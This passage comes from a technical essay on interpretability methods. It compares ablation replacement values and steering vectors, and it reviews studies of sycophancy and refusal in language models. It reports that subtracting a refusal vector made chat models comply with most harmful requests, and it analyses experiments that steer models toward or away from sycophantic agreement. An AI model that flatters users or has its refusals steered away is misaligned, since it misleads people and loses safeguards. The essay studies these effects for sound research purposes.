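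Li and Janson also compared noise with an optimal constant in the larger GPT-2-XL, using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They corrupted the tokens that name the subject with one or the other, restored some activations from the normal run, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. With noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the probability. With an optimal constant, the peak was 42.6%, for layers 30 to 34. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the optimal constant. The optimal constant gave a sharper picture of where the model retrieves the fact, but nobody has an independent answer to check it against.

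#### Removing a circuit and keeping only a circuit

The choice of replacement can matter far more in a keep-only test, which keeps a circuit and replaces everything else, than in an ordinary ablation, which removes the circuit. Oskin ran both tests on a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained for the study. Its components were 46,080 MLP neurons and attention channels (single coordinates of a head's output). For each prediction, Oskin identified a small circuit of the components that contributed most to the predicted token's score.

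| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit removed: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Only the circuit kept: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The removal results differ by at most seven points, which may be little more than noise. Oskin puts the sampling error at about eight points for a proportion near one half with 150 predictions. These components normally promote the predicted token strongly, and all of the replacement values remove that effect.

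A keep-only test replaces the values of tens of thousands of components at once, and many of those components normally push against the predicted token. In Oskin's model, the total push against the token was typically about twenty times the net push in its favour. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes all of that push against the token. Suppose the circuit raises a token's score by 5 and the rest of the model lowers it by 3, so that the normal score is 2. With zeros everywhere else, the score could be 5, and the circuit would pass the test partly because the components that lower the score had been removed.

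Mean values leave typical opposing pushes in place, while resampled values also bring in pushes towards the answers to other prompts. The circuit's own inputs change too, since they come partly from components that now hold replacement values. Given these changes, the small number of surviving predictions is unsurprising. I would not conclude from the 3% that the circuit is irrelevant, or from the 33% that it produces a third of the predictions unaided. In a related test, Oskin found that the model gave the same token 12% of the time with nothing kept at the relevant position, so a keep-only score under zero ablation should be reported with that baseline.

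Oskin also searched directly for a small set of components that would preserve each prediction, using two backgrounds. One was all zeros, and the other was a fixed linear map that estimates what each layer would normally add, given the residual stream it receives. The median set had 16 components with zeros and 18 with the map. The map is only a partial ablation because its output depends on the prompt. By itself, it reproduced the token for a quarter of predictions, and Oskin excluded those predictions. The similar sizes suggest that small sufficient sets are not just a product of zeroing, though they do not show that the two searches found the same components.

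Li and Janson's results for circuits are similar. They searched the 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small for circuits of 1,000 connections that would preserve its performance on the names task. With optimal constants outside the circuit, the best loss gap was 32% lower than with paired values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. The replacement also changed how an earlier, hand-built circuit for this task compared with other circuits. Under the other methods, automatic searches found smaller circuits with gaps 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built one's. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size had a gap only 29% lower.

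Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, since the researchers who built the circuit by hand had studied the mechanism closely. But they acknowledge a risk that constants tuned to preserve the output may activate mechanisms that the model does not normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste a model's capacity. I am less sure that such mechanisms are rare, because Oskin and others observe self-repair, in which the remaining components recover part of the loss after an ablation.

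#### When a gentler replacement finds less

Researchers may be tempted to choose whichever replacement value gives the clearest result. Park and colleagues studied attention heads that become active when a model learns to reason at length. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they mean-ablated five of these "reasoning heads", then five heads from the circuit the model had before this training. In each case, the score on a set of mathematics competition problems fell from about 60 to about 50. Because mean ablation barely separated the two groups, Park and colleagues used zero ablation for their main experiments.

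Under zero ablation, the same model's score on these problems fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the base-model heads. The score fell to zero without a group of heads from a circuit for general-knowledge questions. The groups differed in size, with roughly five to ten heads each, so these figures are not directly comparable with the pilot.

Separating the groups more clearly does not make zero ablation more accurate. Two groups of heads could matter equally for what they carry about each problem but differ in their constant contributions, and mean ablation would then correctly show no difference. The collapse to zero looks more like general damage than the loss of something specific to mathematics. Park and colleagues defend their choice on the grounds that their prompts varied too much in length, content and stage of reasoning to construct a good reference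 mean, and a poor reference set can blur real differences. They also limit their claim to necessity under complete removal, which is what zero ablation tests.

Setting a component to zero sometimes does less damage than setting it to its mean. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated growing numbers of feature maps, the grids of values that each learned filter produces across an image, in networks that classify small images. Zeroing the maps did significantly less damage than replacing them with their means. This is probably because the networks used units that output zero whenever their input is negative, so zero was an ordinary value for a map that had detected nothing. The mean may have looked like a faint detection everywhere. Li and Janson make a similar point about dropout, a training method that randomly switches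 units off. A network trained this way has learned to cope with zeros, so zero comes close to meaning "no information", which is not guaranteed for most parts of a language model.

### Removing a direction is zero ablation

Projecting out a direction d implicitly chooses zero as the replacement value, because the subtraction from the previous section, h − (h·d)d, always leaves a coordinate of zero along d. This is zero ablation of a coordinate, and zero has no special status there. The average activation may be far from zero along d, so the model could be one that never produces a coordinate of zero. For a direction built from the difference between two averages, both groups of prompts may have coordinates well above zero, as in the small model. Projecting out the direction then sets the coordinate below those of both groups.

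The mean-centred version keeps the average coordinate and removes only the variation around it. Li and Janson use it in one of their experiments, where they write it as the mean plus the projected deviation from the mean. If μ is now the average activation vector, that is

h_new = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

and the new coordinate is μ·d. Take the earlier example with d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, −1), whose coordinate is 1, and suppose that μ = (1, 3), whose coordinate is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. The mean-centred projection adds 2d to h, which gives (4.2, 0.6) and a coordinate of 3. This is also the vector that steering by +2 produced in the first section, so for this activation, ablation to the mean *is* a push along the direction.

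The two formulas differ by a constant vector, (μ·d)d. Ordinary projection therefore removes the variation along d and also shifts every activation by a constant amount. If the behaviour stops, either change could be responsible. Jalal-Kamali's ablation of the derail direction and the refusal ablation by Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu both have this ambiguity, since they set the coordinate to zero. Rerunning the experiments with the mean-centred formula would help to separate the two explanations. It requires an average for each layer where the researcher intervenes, but these take little compute.

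The other replacements work for directions as well. In general,

h_new = h − (h·d)d + c d

sets the coordinate to c, which can be the coordinate on a paired prompt, on a random prompt, or at the value that minimises the loss gap.

### Choosing a replacement

To test whether the user's opinion acted through a component on a particular prompt, a researcher should use a paired value, because it changes the least and stays closest to what the model would have computed without the opinion. If the neutral prompt also differs in length or tone, the replacement carries those differences too, and the result may partly reflect them.

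Optimal ablation is the best way to test whether a model needs a component's information at all, because it replaces the component's output with the constant that least harms performance. The mean takes less compute to find and is a good approximation when later computation is roughly linear in the component. In sycophancy experiments, the reference set for either constant should include prompts with wrong opinions, right opinions and no opinion, or the constant may preserve the signal under study.

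Resampling uses values that the component actually takes, so the replacements are not unnatural in themselves, though these values can still clash with the rest of the prompt. It is useful for checking whether a behaviour survives realistic disruption, if the researcher draws many replacements per prompt and reports the spread. In the small model, a single draw would give agreement or no agreement with equal probability.

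Zero is the right replacement value when someone intends to delete the component, for example to make the model smaller or to switch off a behaviour permanently by projecting out a direction. Deletion will also remove the constant part of the component's output, so the test should remove it too.

When time allows, running several replacements, as Li and Subramani did for their circuits, is more informative than arguing over which one to use. A finding is more convincing if they all give the same result, and differing results are useful too. The small model stops agreeing with the user under the paired value but continues under the optimal constant. This implies that the behaviour needs m to be high enough but does not need m to rise when the user states an opinion.

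## What does it show when adding a direction produces a behaviour?

Adding a direction to a model's activations can produce a behaviour that the direction never causes in normal use. Suppose the user of the small model states no opinion, so u = 0 and the score is y = m, where m is normally 2. Steering by +7 raises both m and the score to 9, above the threshold of 8, so the model agrees. But m never exceeds 5 without an intervention. If a researcher instead sets m to 5, its value when the user states a wrong opinion, the score is 5 and the model does not agree.

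So a large enough push on m is sufficient for agreement, but the values m takes without steering are not. The steering result supports a claim about control, namely that a push of this size along this direction moves the output past the threshold on this input. It does not show that the model uses the direction to produce the behaviour when it is not being steered.

Adding a direction may produce a behaviour even if the direction has no effect in normal use. Suppose the small model has a second component n that is 0 on every input without steering, and the score is y = 2u + m + um + n. Adding 7 to n at u = 0 also gives a score of 9 and makes the model agree.

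### Building and scaling a steering vector

A steering vector is usually a difference of averages, like the directions described earlier. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, built one for refusal as

s = (average of h over harmful prompts) − (average of h over harmless prompts)

where h is the residual stream at one layer and one token position. They used 128 prompts of each kind, computed a vector for each layer and for each position after the user's instruction, and kept the best one for each model. They then added αs at every token of the prompt and the response, with a positive α to cause refusals and a negative α to prevent them.

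The strength α means little without the length of the vector. The formula above does not rescale s to length 1, so α = 1 moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one, at the layer and position that s came from. In the small model, s = 5 − 2 = 3, so α = 1 moves m from 2 to 5. The push of 7 that makes the model agree requires an α of about 2.3.

Other papers measure steering strength in different units. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, steered with sparse autoencoder features, adding each at twice its highest activation in their dataset. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* multiplies its strength by a factor σ, presumably the standard deviation of the activations along the direction, as in the earlier truthfulness work it builds on. If so, a strength of 10 shifts activations by ten standard deviations, which few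 if any would reach naturally.

Researchers measure the effect by counting responses of a given kind, such as refusals, or by comparing the log-probabilities of two possible answers. Log-probabilities can show that adding the direction made an answer more likely, even if the model gives the same answer as before.

### A push far larger than any natural change

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a successful steering vector recreates the activation a model naturally has when it does the task. They had Qwen2.5-7B turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples followed by a query. They hid the task in a second version of each prompt by shuffling the answers among the examples. They then steered the model on the shuffled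 prompts to restore the right answer.

They built each vector by averaging, over 45 correct prompts, the outputs of the attention heads that did most to restore the right answer. They multiplied this average by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama, strengths they had chosen on separate prompts, and added it once, at the last token of the prompt. Activations naturally differ between the correct and shuffled versions of a prompt, and the added vector was 77 times as long as the median difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

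Shih and colleagues scored every intervention against a reference intervention, in which they copied the correct prompt's activations into the last token at the chosen layer and every later one. The reference intervention restored the right answer on all 64 test prompts. A score of 1 means an intervention increased the right answer's lead over an alternative answer by as much as the reference did, and 0 means no increase.

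| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector cut to the length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct prompt's activation, copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Full length, along the prompt's own natural change | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Full length, along the average natural change | 0.613 | 0.085 |
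| Full length, along the other task's vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Full length, along a random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The first three rows repeat the small model's pattern. A large push changes the answer, while the activation the model has when it does the task correctly hardly helps. There is no sign of a threshold, at least in Qwen, where dividing 0.544 by 77 gives 0.0071 and the measured effect of the shortened vector was 0.0073. The shortened vector seems to do so little simply because the natural change at that point is so small.

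This does not rule out that the model naturally uses a similar direction elsewhere. The experiment copied the activation for only one token at one layer, and the earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt. The model may represent the task at those earlier tokens or build that representation in later layers. Shih and colleagues also chose both settings because steering worked well there, so the results describe two successful cases rather than steering in general.

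The last four rows are equal-norm controls, which add vectors of the same size in other directions. In Llama none of them scored above 0.085, so the effect depended on the direction. In Qwen three of the four scored at least as high as the steering vector, including the vector for translating into Spanish. A researcher who had tested only the random direction would have seen 0.544 for the steering vector and 0.175 for the control, and might well have concluded that the Qwen vector was specific to the past tense. The two settings differ in task, layer and strength as well as in model, so they don't show that Llama is generally more selective than Qwen.

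Shih and colleagues also tested whether such vectors convey something like "give the correct answer". They had the models answer with one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped which label the prompt assigned to the right answer. A vector with that meaning should have switched labels too, but these did not. In Qwen, steering favoured the same label under both assignments, by 1.41 and 0.78 on the log-probability scale, averaged over seven vectors. Without steering, Qwen followed the swap for 93.3% of the pairs. In Llama, the part of the effect that depended on the assignment favoured the wrong answer.

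In another test they added a vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. The task-specific effect survived only if they subtracted the vector late, from about layer 22 of 28 in Qwen and between layers 18 and 25 of 32 in Llama. If the model had quickly converted the vector into its own task representation, the effect should have survived an earlier subtraction.

### How a push towards refusal spreads

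Cheng and colleagues traced how a refusal vector affects later layers in three chat models with two to eight billion parameters. Each attention head computes scores, which determine how much it takes from each earlier token, and values, which are the content it takes. A steering vector could act through the scores, the values or the MLPs.

Cheng and colleagues separated these routes by blocking them one at a time. To block the route through the attention scores, they ran the model without steering at each step of a response, saved every attention score, and reran the step with steering, using the saved scores. When no route was blocked, steering made the models comply with 80% to 85% of harmful requests and refuse at least 97% of harmless ones.

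| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering success |
|---|---|
| Changes to attention scores | 8.83 points |
| All changes to attention values | 64.00 points |
| The vector's direct contribution to the values | 47.00 points |
| The vector's direct contribution to the MLPs' inputs | 45.17 points |

The paper reports these losses as percentages, but they are percentage-point differences between success rates. The steered heads mostly attend to the same tokens as before but pass on different content. Ordinary refusal may work differently, because heads may first have to find the words that distinguish a harmful prompt from a harmless one, whereas a steering vector can supply the result of that search directly.

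Cheng and colleagues also trained two other refusal vectors for Gemma and Llama by gradient descent. The vectors for a given model pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet the connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector worked well for the others. Many different vectors can therefore act through the same later components, so successful steering with one is weak evidence that it is *the* refusal direction. Most of a vector's entries may also matter little. In Llama, zeroing all but 9 of the 3,072 entries lowered the success rate on a new set of harmful prompts by only about 5%.

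The study covers only refusal, at one layer per model, and compares steered runs with unsteered ones. Its circuits show how the effect of an added direction spreads through the model, not how the model produces refusals without steering.

### Reaching the output through a dormant path

Using natural values instead of large pushes does not remove every problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an illusion that can arise when researchers copy a direction's coordinate from one run into another. The intervention changes the output as expected, but through a path that is normally dormant.

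A version of their toy example has three neurons with values h = (m, 0, m) and an output of 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals m, and it comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron also equals m but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output but is always 0.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the unread neuron with the dormant one. The coordinate of h along v is 2/√2 when m = 2 and 5/√2 when m = 5. Copying the coordinate from the m = 5 run into the m = 2 run adds (3/√2)v = (1.5, 1.5, 0), so h changes from (2, 0, 2) to (3.5, 1.5, 2). The output becomes 2 × 1.5 + 2 = 5, the same as when m = 5.

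The direction v leaves out the only neuron that normally affects the output, yet a researcher might conclude that the network uses v to carry m. The first neuron supplies the information about m, and the second turns it into an effect on the output. The copied coordinate also has a value that occurs naturally, so checking its size would not reveal the problem. Ablation gives the same false impression, because projecting v out of the run with m = 5 leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5) and an output of 0. Copying the two neurons separately exposes the illusion. Neither copy changes the output, because the output ignores the first neuron and the second is 0 in both runs.

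Makelov and colleagues also report this effect in real language models, both in completing a sentence with the right name and in recalling facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the technical definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argue that the illusions in real models were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

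The toy network lends some support to the first objection. The direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 also includes the unread neuron, yet copying its coordinate changes h from (2, 0, 2) to (5, 0, 5), which is what the network would have computed. An unread part is therefore harmless by itself. The problem with v comes from its dormant part, and Wu and colleagues' reply does not rule that problem out.

Some steering vectors are more prone to this problem than others. In the toy network, a difference of averages is (3, 0, 3), which leaves out the dormant second neuron because its value is the same in both groups. A vector that researchers train to change the output can include that neuron, since the output responds twice as strongly to it as to the third. Even a difference of averages could activate a dormant path if the added vector is large enough to switch on neurons that ordinary inputs leave off.

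### Steering sycophancy

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery et al., 2024) established the standard method for building steering vectors and applied it to sycophancy, among other behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions, mostly from existing datasets, into pairs of prompts that differed only in the final answer letter, which matched the behaviour in one prompt but not the other. For each pair, they subtracted the non-matching prompt's activations at that letter from the matching prompt's, then averaged the differences over many pairs to get the vector. Adding the vector made sycophantic answers more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely.

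*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* instead trains linear classifiers to tell sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses, then uses the classifiers' weights as steering directions. The table gives the percentage of initially right answers that became wrong after the user expressed doubt.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
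| Attention heads, fitted direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP, fitted direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, fitted direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The effect on Llama is large, but a random direction accounts for 9 of the 26.7 points. The effect on Gemma is less certain. Its percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the full dataset. If that was the size, the count went from 35 of 86 answers to 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemma's accuracy after the challenge rose more clearly, from 42.6% to 53.6%, but assuming the same test set size, over half of that gain came from questions it first answered wrongly and then corrected. That change is useful, but it is not a reduction in sycophancy as the paper defines it.

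The results also show that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether steering along its direction will work. In Gemma, a classifier on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy, but steering along its direction did not change the sycophancy rate. Steering several MLP layers at once could produce broken text such as "Einstein, but Einstein...".

Steering the attention heads helped less consistently on two other sets of questions. Gemma's rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of science questions. Llama's rate fell by 5.1 points on MMLU, where the instruction to stay truthful worked just as well, and by 6.7 points on ARC.

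The heads that best predict sycophancy attend strongly to the user's disagreement and to the model's own apology. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* suggests that steering works by reducing this attention. That explanation needs a direct test, because steering adds a vector to a head's output after the head's attention weights have been computed. The vector could change where later heads attend, but Cheng and colleagues' results for refusal suggest that such changes may contribute little to steering's effect.

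Reducing sycophancy is also a different test from producing it. In the small model with a wrong opinion, steering by −3 lowers m from 5 to 2 and stops the agreement. This is the same intervention as replacing m with its paired value, and it keeps m within its natural range. Successfully steering away from a behaviour therefore resembles an ablation. It does not show that steering equally far in the other direction would make a neutral model sycophantic, and adding 3 at u = 0 does not make the small model sycophantic.

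### Variation between inputs

Because of its interaction term, the small model responds twice as strongly to the same push when the user has stated a wrong opinion. In real models, the effect can vary much more. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that a vector that works on average often has little effect on some inputs and pushes others the wrong way. An average gain of 2 points could come from a gain of 6 on half the prompts and a loss of 2 on the rest.

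Braun studied 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences within training pairs pointed the same way and the vector separated the two kinds of example well. Vectors built from differently worded prompts for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction is often a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. A vector that averages many different changes can still steer the model effectively, but it is unlikely to be a single quantity that the model computes on every input.

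*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found a simpler predictor for tasks with one-token answers. Billa applied a model's final output matrix to its activations at earlier layers and counted how often this already gave the right token. Over 24 controlled pairs of categories, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strength of the steering effect, depending on the model. Steering by continent worked well, while steering by whether a number was odd or even did almost nothing.

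Billa's explanation is that the output matrix maps an effective vector onto the target word. If so, steering may sometimes work by raising a word's score fairly directly, with little use of the computation that normally determines the word. This seems less likely for refusal, which takes more than one word and which Billa could steer from a middle layer.

If adding a direction has no effect, that is also only weak evidence that the information is absent. A small trained network could recover the right answer from layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B for over 70% of prompts in each of five factual tasks, but steering at that layer had no effect. The information was present in a form that adding a vector could not use.

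### When steering is good evidence

Steering has one clear advantage over ablation in that it can work even when several components carry the same signal. Removing one of those components may change nothing, but adding to one can still increase the total signal. Danilov and colleagues chose steering for this reason. In a preliminary check, ablating single features rarely changed the behaviour they knew to be associated with each feature. They then looked for features that distinguish Gemma-3-4B's default assistant from characters it plays, and found that steering with some of them made a character start talking like an AI assistant.

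Steering strongly in almost any direction has some effect, however, so such findings need controls of matching size. Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to match the real features. Depending on the layer, 40% to 72% of these had an effect consistent enough to pass their first filter. But 69% to 85% of those that passed had no coherent effect across different kinds of prompt, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. None of the random directions brought out the assistant. This is fairly good evidence that the assistant features have a specific effect, even at unnatural strengths.

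A graded response is also stronger evidence that a direction can control a behaviour, though it doesn't show that the model naturally uses that direction. If the behaviour rises steadily with a positive push and falls with a negative one, a lucky disturbance becomes a less plausible explanation. Steering the attention heads changed sycophancy in this way, while steering the MLPs and the residual stream gave erratic results. But an idle component can also produce a graded response. In the small model, the score rises by exactly 1 for each unit added to the idle component n.

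The most demanding test is to change an internal value and check whether later steps compute the right consequences from it. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned models to write down a puzzle's state after each move. They then flipped one bit of a model's internal record of the current state, without changing the written text. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave the answer that follows from the altered state under the puzzle's rules on 80% of test items in one puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

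They also built a steering vector for the first puzzle, and it produced the intended next state on 64.3% of new examples. The vector's cosine similarity with the bit edit was only 0.254, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions where the edit took place. Someone who saw only the answers could easily have mistaken one intervention for the other.

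## Why can a direction produce a behaviour that survives its removal?

The model may have another route to the behaviour, it may never have used the direction, or the removal may have left enough of the signal in place. All three explanations predict that adding the direction will produce the behaviour and removing it won't stop it. In the small model, adding 7 to either m or the idle component n makes the model agree when the user has stated no opinion. Removing n never stops the model from agreeing, and fixing m at its mean doesn't stop it from agreeing with a wrong opinion. A researcher who looks only at whether the model agrees therefore can't tell m from n, even though m supplies 10 of the 12 points in the normal score and n supplies none.

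### Four pairs of results

| Removing the direction | Adding the direction | What the pair is compatible with |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour stops | Behaviour appears | The model relies on the direction. Or the removal does general damage and the push works through a dormant path. |
| Behaviour stops | Nothing happens | The behaviour needs the direction together with something that the neutral prompt lacks. Or the direction is a constant that the mechanism needs in order to run. |
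| Behaviour survives | Behaviour appears | Another route is enough by itself. Or the model never uses the direction, or the removal was too mild or too local. |
| Behaviour survives | Nothing happens | The direction is irrelevant. Or it contributes, but too little to change the answer by itself. |

The refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues found belong in the first row, and their check for general damage makes the simpler reading more likely there. But every row has more than one reading, so a pair of results narrows down the possible mechanisms but doesn't identify one.

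### AND gates, OR gates and a threshold

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the middle two rows with logic gates. Suppose a component C drives the behaviour and takes its input from A and B, which are both on for prompts that produce the behaviour and off for neutral prompts. Noising copies a neutral value into a behaviour-producing run to test whether a component is necessary. Denoising copies a value from a behaviour-producing run into a neutral run to test whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour.

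| | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Noising: switch A off while B stays on | Behaviour stops | Behaviour survives |
| Denoising: switch A on while B stays off | Nothing happens | Behaviour appears |

Under AND, each input is necessary and neither is sufficient. Under OR, each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

Someone who runs only one of these experiments will therefore miss components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute to a sum. It proves that noising and denoising both fully recover ADDER gates, but only noising fully recovers AND gates and only denoising fully recovers OR gates. The smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour includes every input to an AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest set of components whose removal breaks the behaviour includes every input to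 an OR gate but only one input to each AND gate. Two teams could therefore correctly list different components for the same behaviour if one looked for what preserves it and the other for what breaks it.

The small model contains such a gate. Let d be the user's opinion as it reaches the score without passing through m, so that the score is y = 2d + m + dm. Setting d and m independently to their values with and without an opinion gives four scores.

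| | m = 5 (opinion) | m = 2 (no opinion) |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1 (opinion) | 12 | 6 |
| d = 0 (no opinion) | 5 | 2 |

The model agrees when the score exceeds 8, which requires both d and m, so the equations form an AND gate. If the threshold were 4, either would be enough and the same equations would form an OR gate. The behaviour on ordinary prompts would not change, since the two natural scores are still 12 and 2. But m would now belong in the third row of the table of results, because setting m to its opinion value would make the model agree on a neutral prompt, while setting it to its no-opinion value would not stop the model from agreeing with a wrong opinion.

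With a threshold of 5.5, m falls in the fourth row. Lowering m to 2 leaves a score of 6, so the model still agrees. Raising m to 5 on a neutral prompt gives a score of 5, which is too low to produce agreement. Both tests are therefore negative, even though the component contributes 6 points. Reporting the scores as well as the answers would reveal its effect.

Saturation can have the same effect as a low threshold. The Alignment Forum post *How to Think About Activation Patching* points out that if many heads carry the same signal and the signal quickly saturates, restoring any one head can restore the output even if none is necessary.

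*Causes and Conditions* (1965), by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, addresses this problem using the example of a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not necessary, because a house can catch fire in other ways. But it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient. Mackie called this an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

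Mackie's fire can be written as (A AND B) OR C, where A is the short circuit. In a language model, A could be a sycophancy direction, B a user's stated opinion, and C a system prompt that tells the model to please people. Adding A on a prompt without an opinion has no effect, because B is missing. Removing A under the people-pleasing system prompt has no effect either, because C is enough. On a prompt with an opinion and no such instruction, A passes the tests for both sufficiency and necessity. The results therefore depend on what the researcher holds fixed, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* asks researchers to state this before they claim necessity. As a practical step, it recommends running both noising and denoising.

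### Three modes of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report results on sycophancy that seem to fit the third row. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google, 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager who wants an employee to sign off on misleading results. The model responded to each situation as a neutral character and as three sycophantic ones: one who agreed out of warmth, one who wanted approval, and one who wanted to avoid conflict.

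For each situation, they subtracted the neutral character's activation from each sycophantic character's. They then extracted a few directions for each mode of sycophancy using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

To test sufficiency, Jain and colleagues ran the neutral prompt and added the mode's average difference, restricted to its top eight directions, at layer 18. The score is the fraction of the "behavioral shift" between the neutral and sycophantic characters that this recovered, a term that their algorithm does not define. To test necessity, they ran the sycophantic prompt, projected out the top 32 directions at the last token of one layer, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved:

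necessity = (KL_ablated − KL_random) / (KL_layer − KL_random)

Each KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unablated run. KL_random is measured after removing random directions, and KL_layer after setting the whole layer's output to zero.

| | Warmth | Approval | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of shift recovered, layer 18 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation of that share | 2.30 | 0.34 | 2.32 |
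| Necessity, layer 18 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| Necessity, layer 22 | 0.063 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the directions summarise each mode well, but that the model does not need them because it represents the modes redundantly. Extracting directions with a second method, independent component analysis, gave similar necessity scores for two modes and a higher score, 0.068, for the third mode, approval.

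The sufficiency of 0.98 and the necessity of 0.008 are on different scales. A sufficiency of 1 means that the neutral character has become as sycophantic as the sycophantic one. A necessity of 1 would mean that removing a few directions does as much damage as wiping out a whole layer. Directions could carry all of a model's sycophancy and still have a necessity far below 1, because a layer also carries grammar, the topic and other information the next token depends on.

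We can roughly convert the necessity score of 0.063 into a divergence using the paper's other figures. For the warm character, removing ten attention heads gave a divergence of 0.070, which Jain and colleagues equate with 4.4% of the full-layer effect. The full-layer effect would then be about 1.6, and the necessity score would correspond to a divergence of about 0.1, provided both calculations use the same full-layer figure. A fall in the most likely token's probability from 90% to 72% gives a divergence of that size. This is a modest change to one token, and we can't infer from it whether the complete reply would have been less sycophantic.

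The ablation was also applied only at the last token. The instruction to play a people-pleaser was still in the prompt, and the activations at all the earlier tokens were intact, so attention heads in later layers could read the instruction from those tokens and restore what had been removed. Jalal-Kamali removed the derail direction at all 80 layers to prevent this kind of recovery. Another weakness is that projecting out the directions sets their coordinates to zero. Jain and colleagues could instead have used the neutral character's coordinates for the same situation as a natural paired replacement, since they had already recorded those activations.

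One of their own checks counts against redundancy, at least at the token they ablated. They removed the top ten directions at layer 18 and trained a classifier to identify the character from what was left. It recognised the neutral character every time, but its success rates on the three sycophantic modes were 0.41, 0.29 and 0.31. These average 0.34, and guessing among three modes would give 0.33. So the remaining activations still showed whether the character was sycophantic, but hardly anything about which mode it was in. If the model stored the mode redundantly at that token, a classifier should have found the copy. (It did somewhat better in the last layers tested, with an average of about 0.5 at layer 34.)

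The sufficiency results also vary in quality. The score for approval is fairly consistent across situations. For the other two modes, the standard deviations are close to the mean or several times larger, so some situations must have overshot the full shift by a wide margin or moved the wrong way. The average for conflict avoidance fell from 1.53 with four directions to 0.40 with eight and 0.12 with sixteen, and Jain and colleagues call it unreliable. Their study is good evidence that a few directions can make Gemma sound ingratiating. The redundancy remains a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require a much broader ablation.

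#### Two heads removed together

Jain and colleagues also removed pairs of attention heads and divided the joint effect by the sum of the two separate effects. They call a pair synergistic if this ratio is above 1 and redundant if it is below 1. But if either head alone is enough to produce the behaviour (an OR gate), removing one does nothing and removing both stops the behaviour, so redundancy should make the joint effect larger than the sum.

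Divergences complicate this further, because a small change in the output produces a divergence roughly proportional to its square. If two heads push the output equally far in the same direction, removing both doubles the change and quadruples the divergence compared with removing one, which gives a ratio of 2 without any interaction. If they push equally far in opposite directions, the ratio is near 0.

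The highest ratio Jain and colleagues report for a pair is 1.74, which simple addition of the two heads' separate effects could explain. One of their "strongly redundant" pairs has a ratio of 0.235, and removing both heads changed the output less (0.004) than removing one alone (0.011). That looks more like two heads with opposing effects than a head and its backup. The same ambiguity between backup and opposition recurs throughout research on self-repair.

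### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

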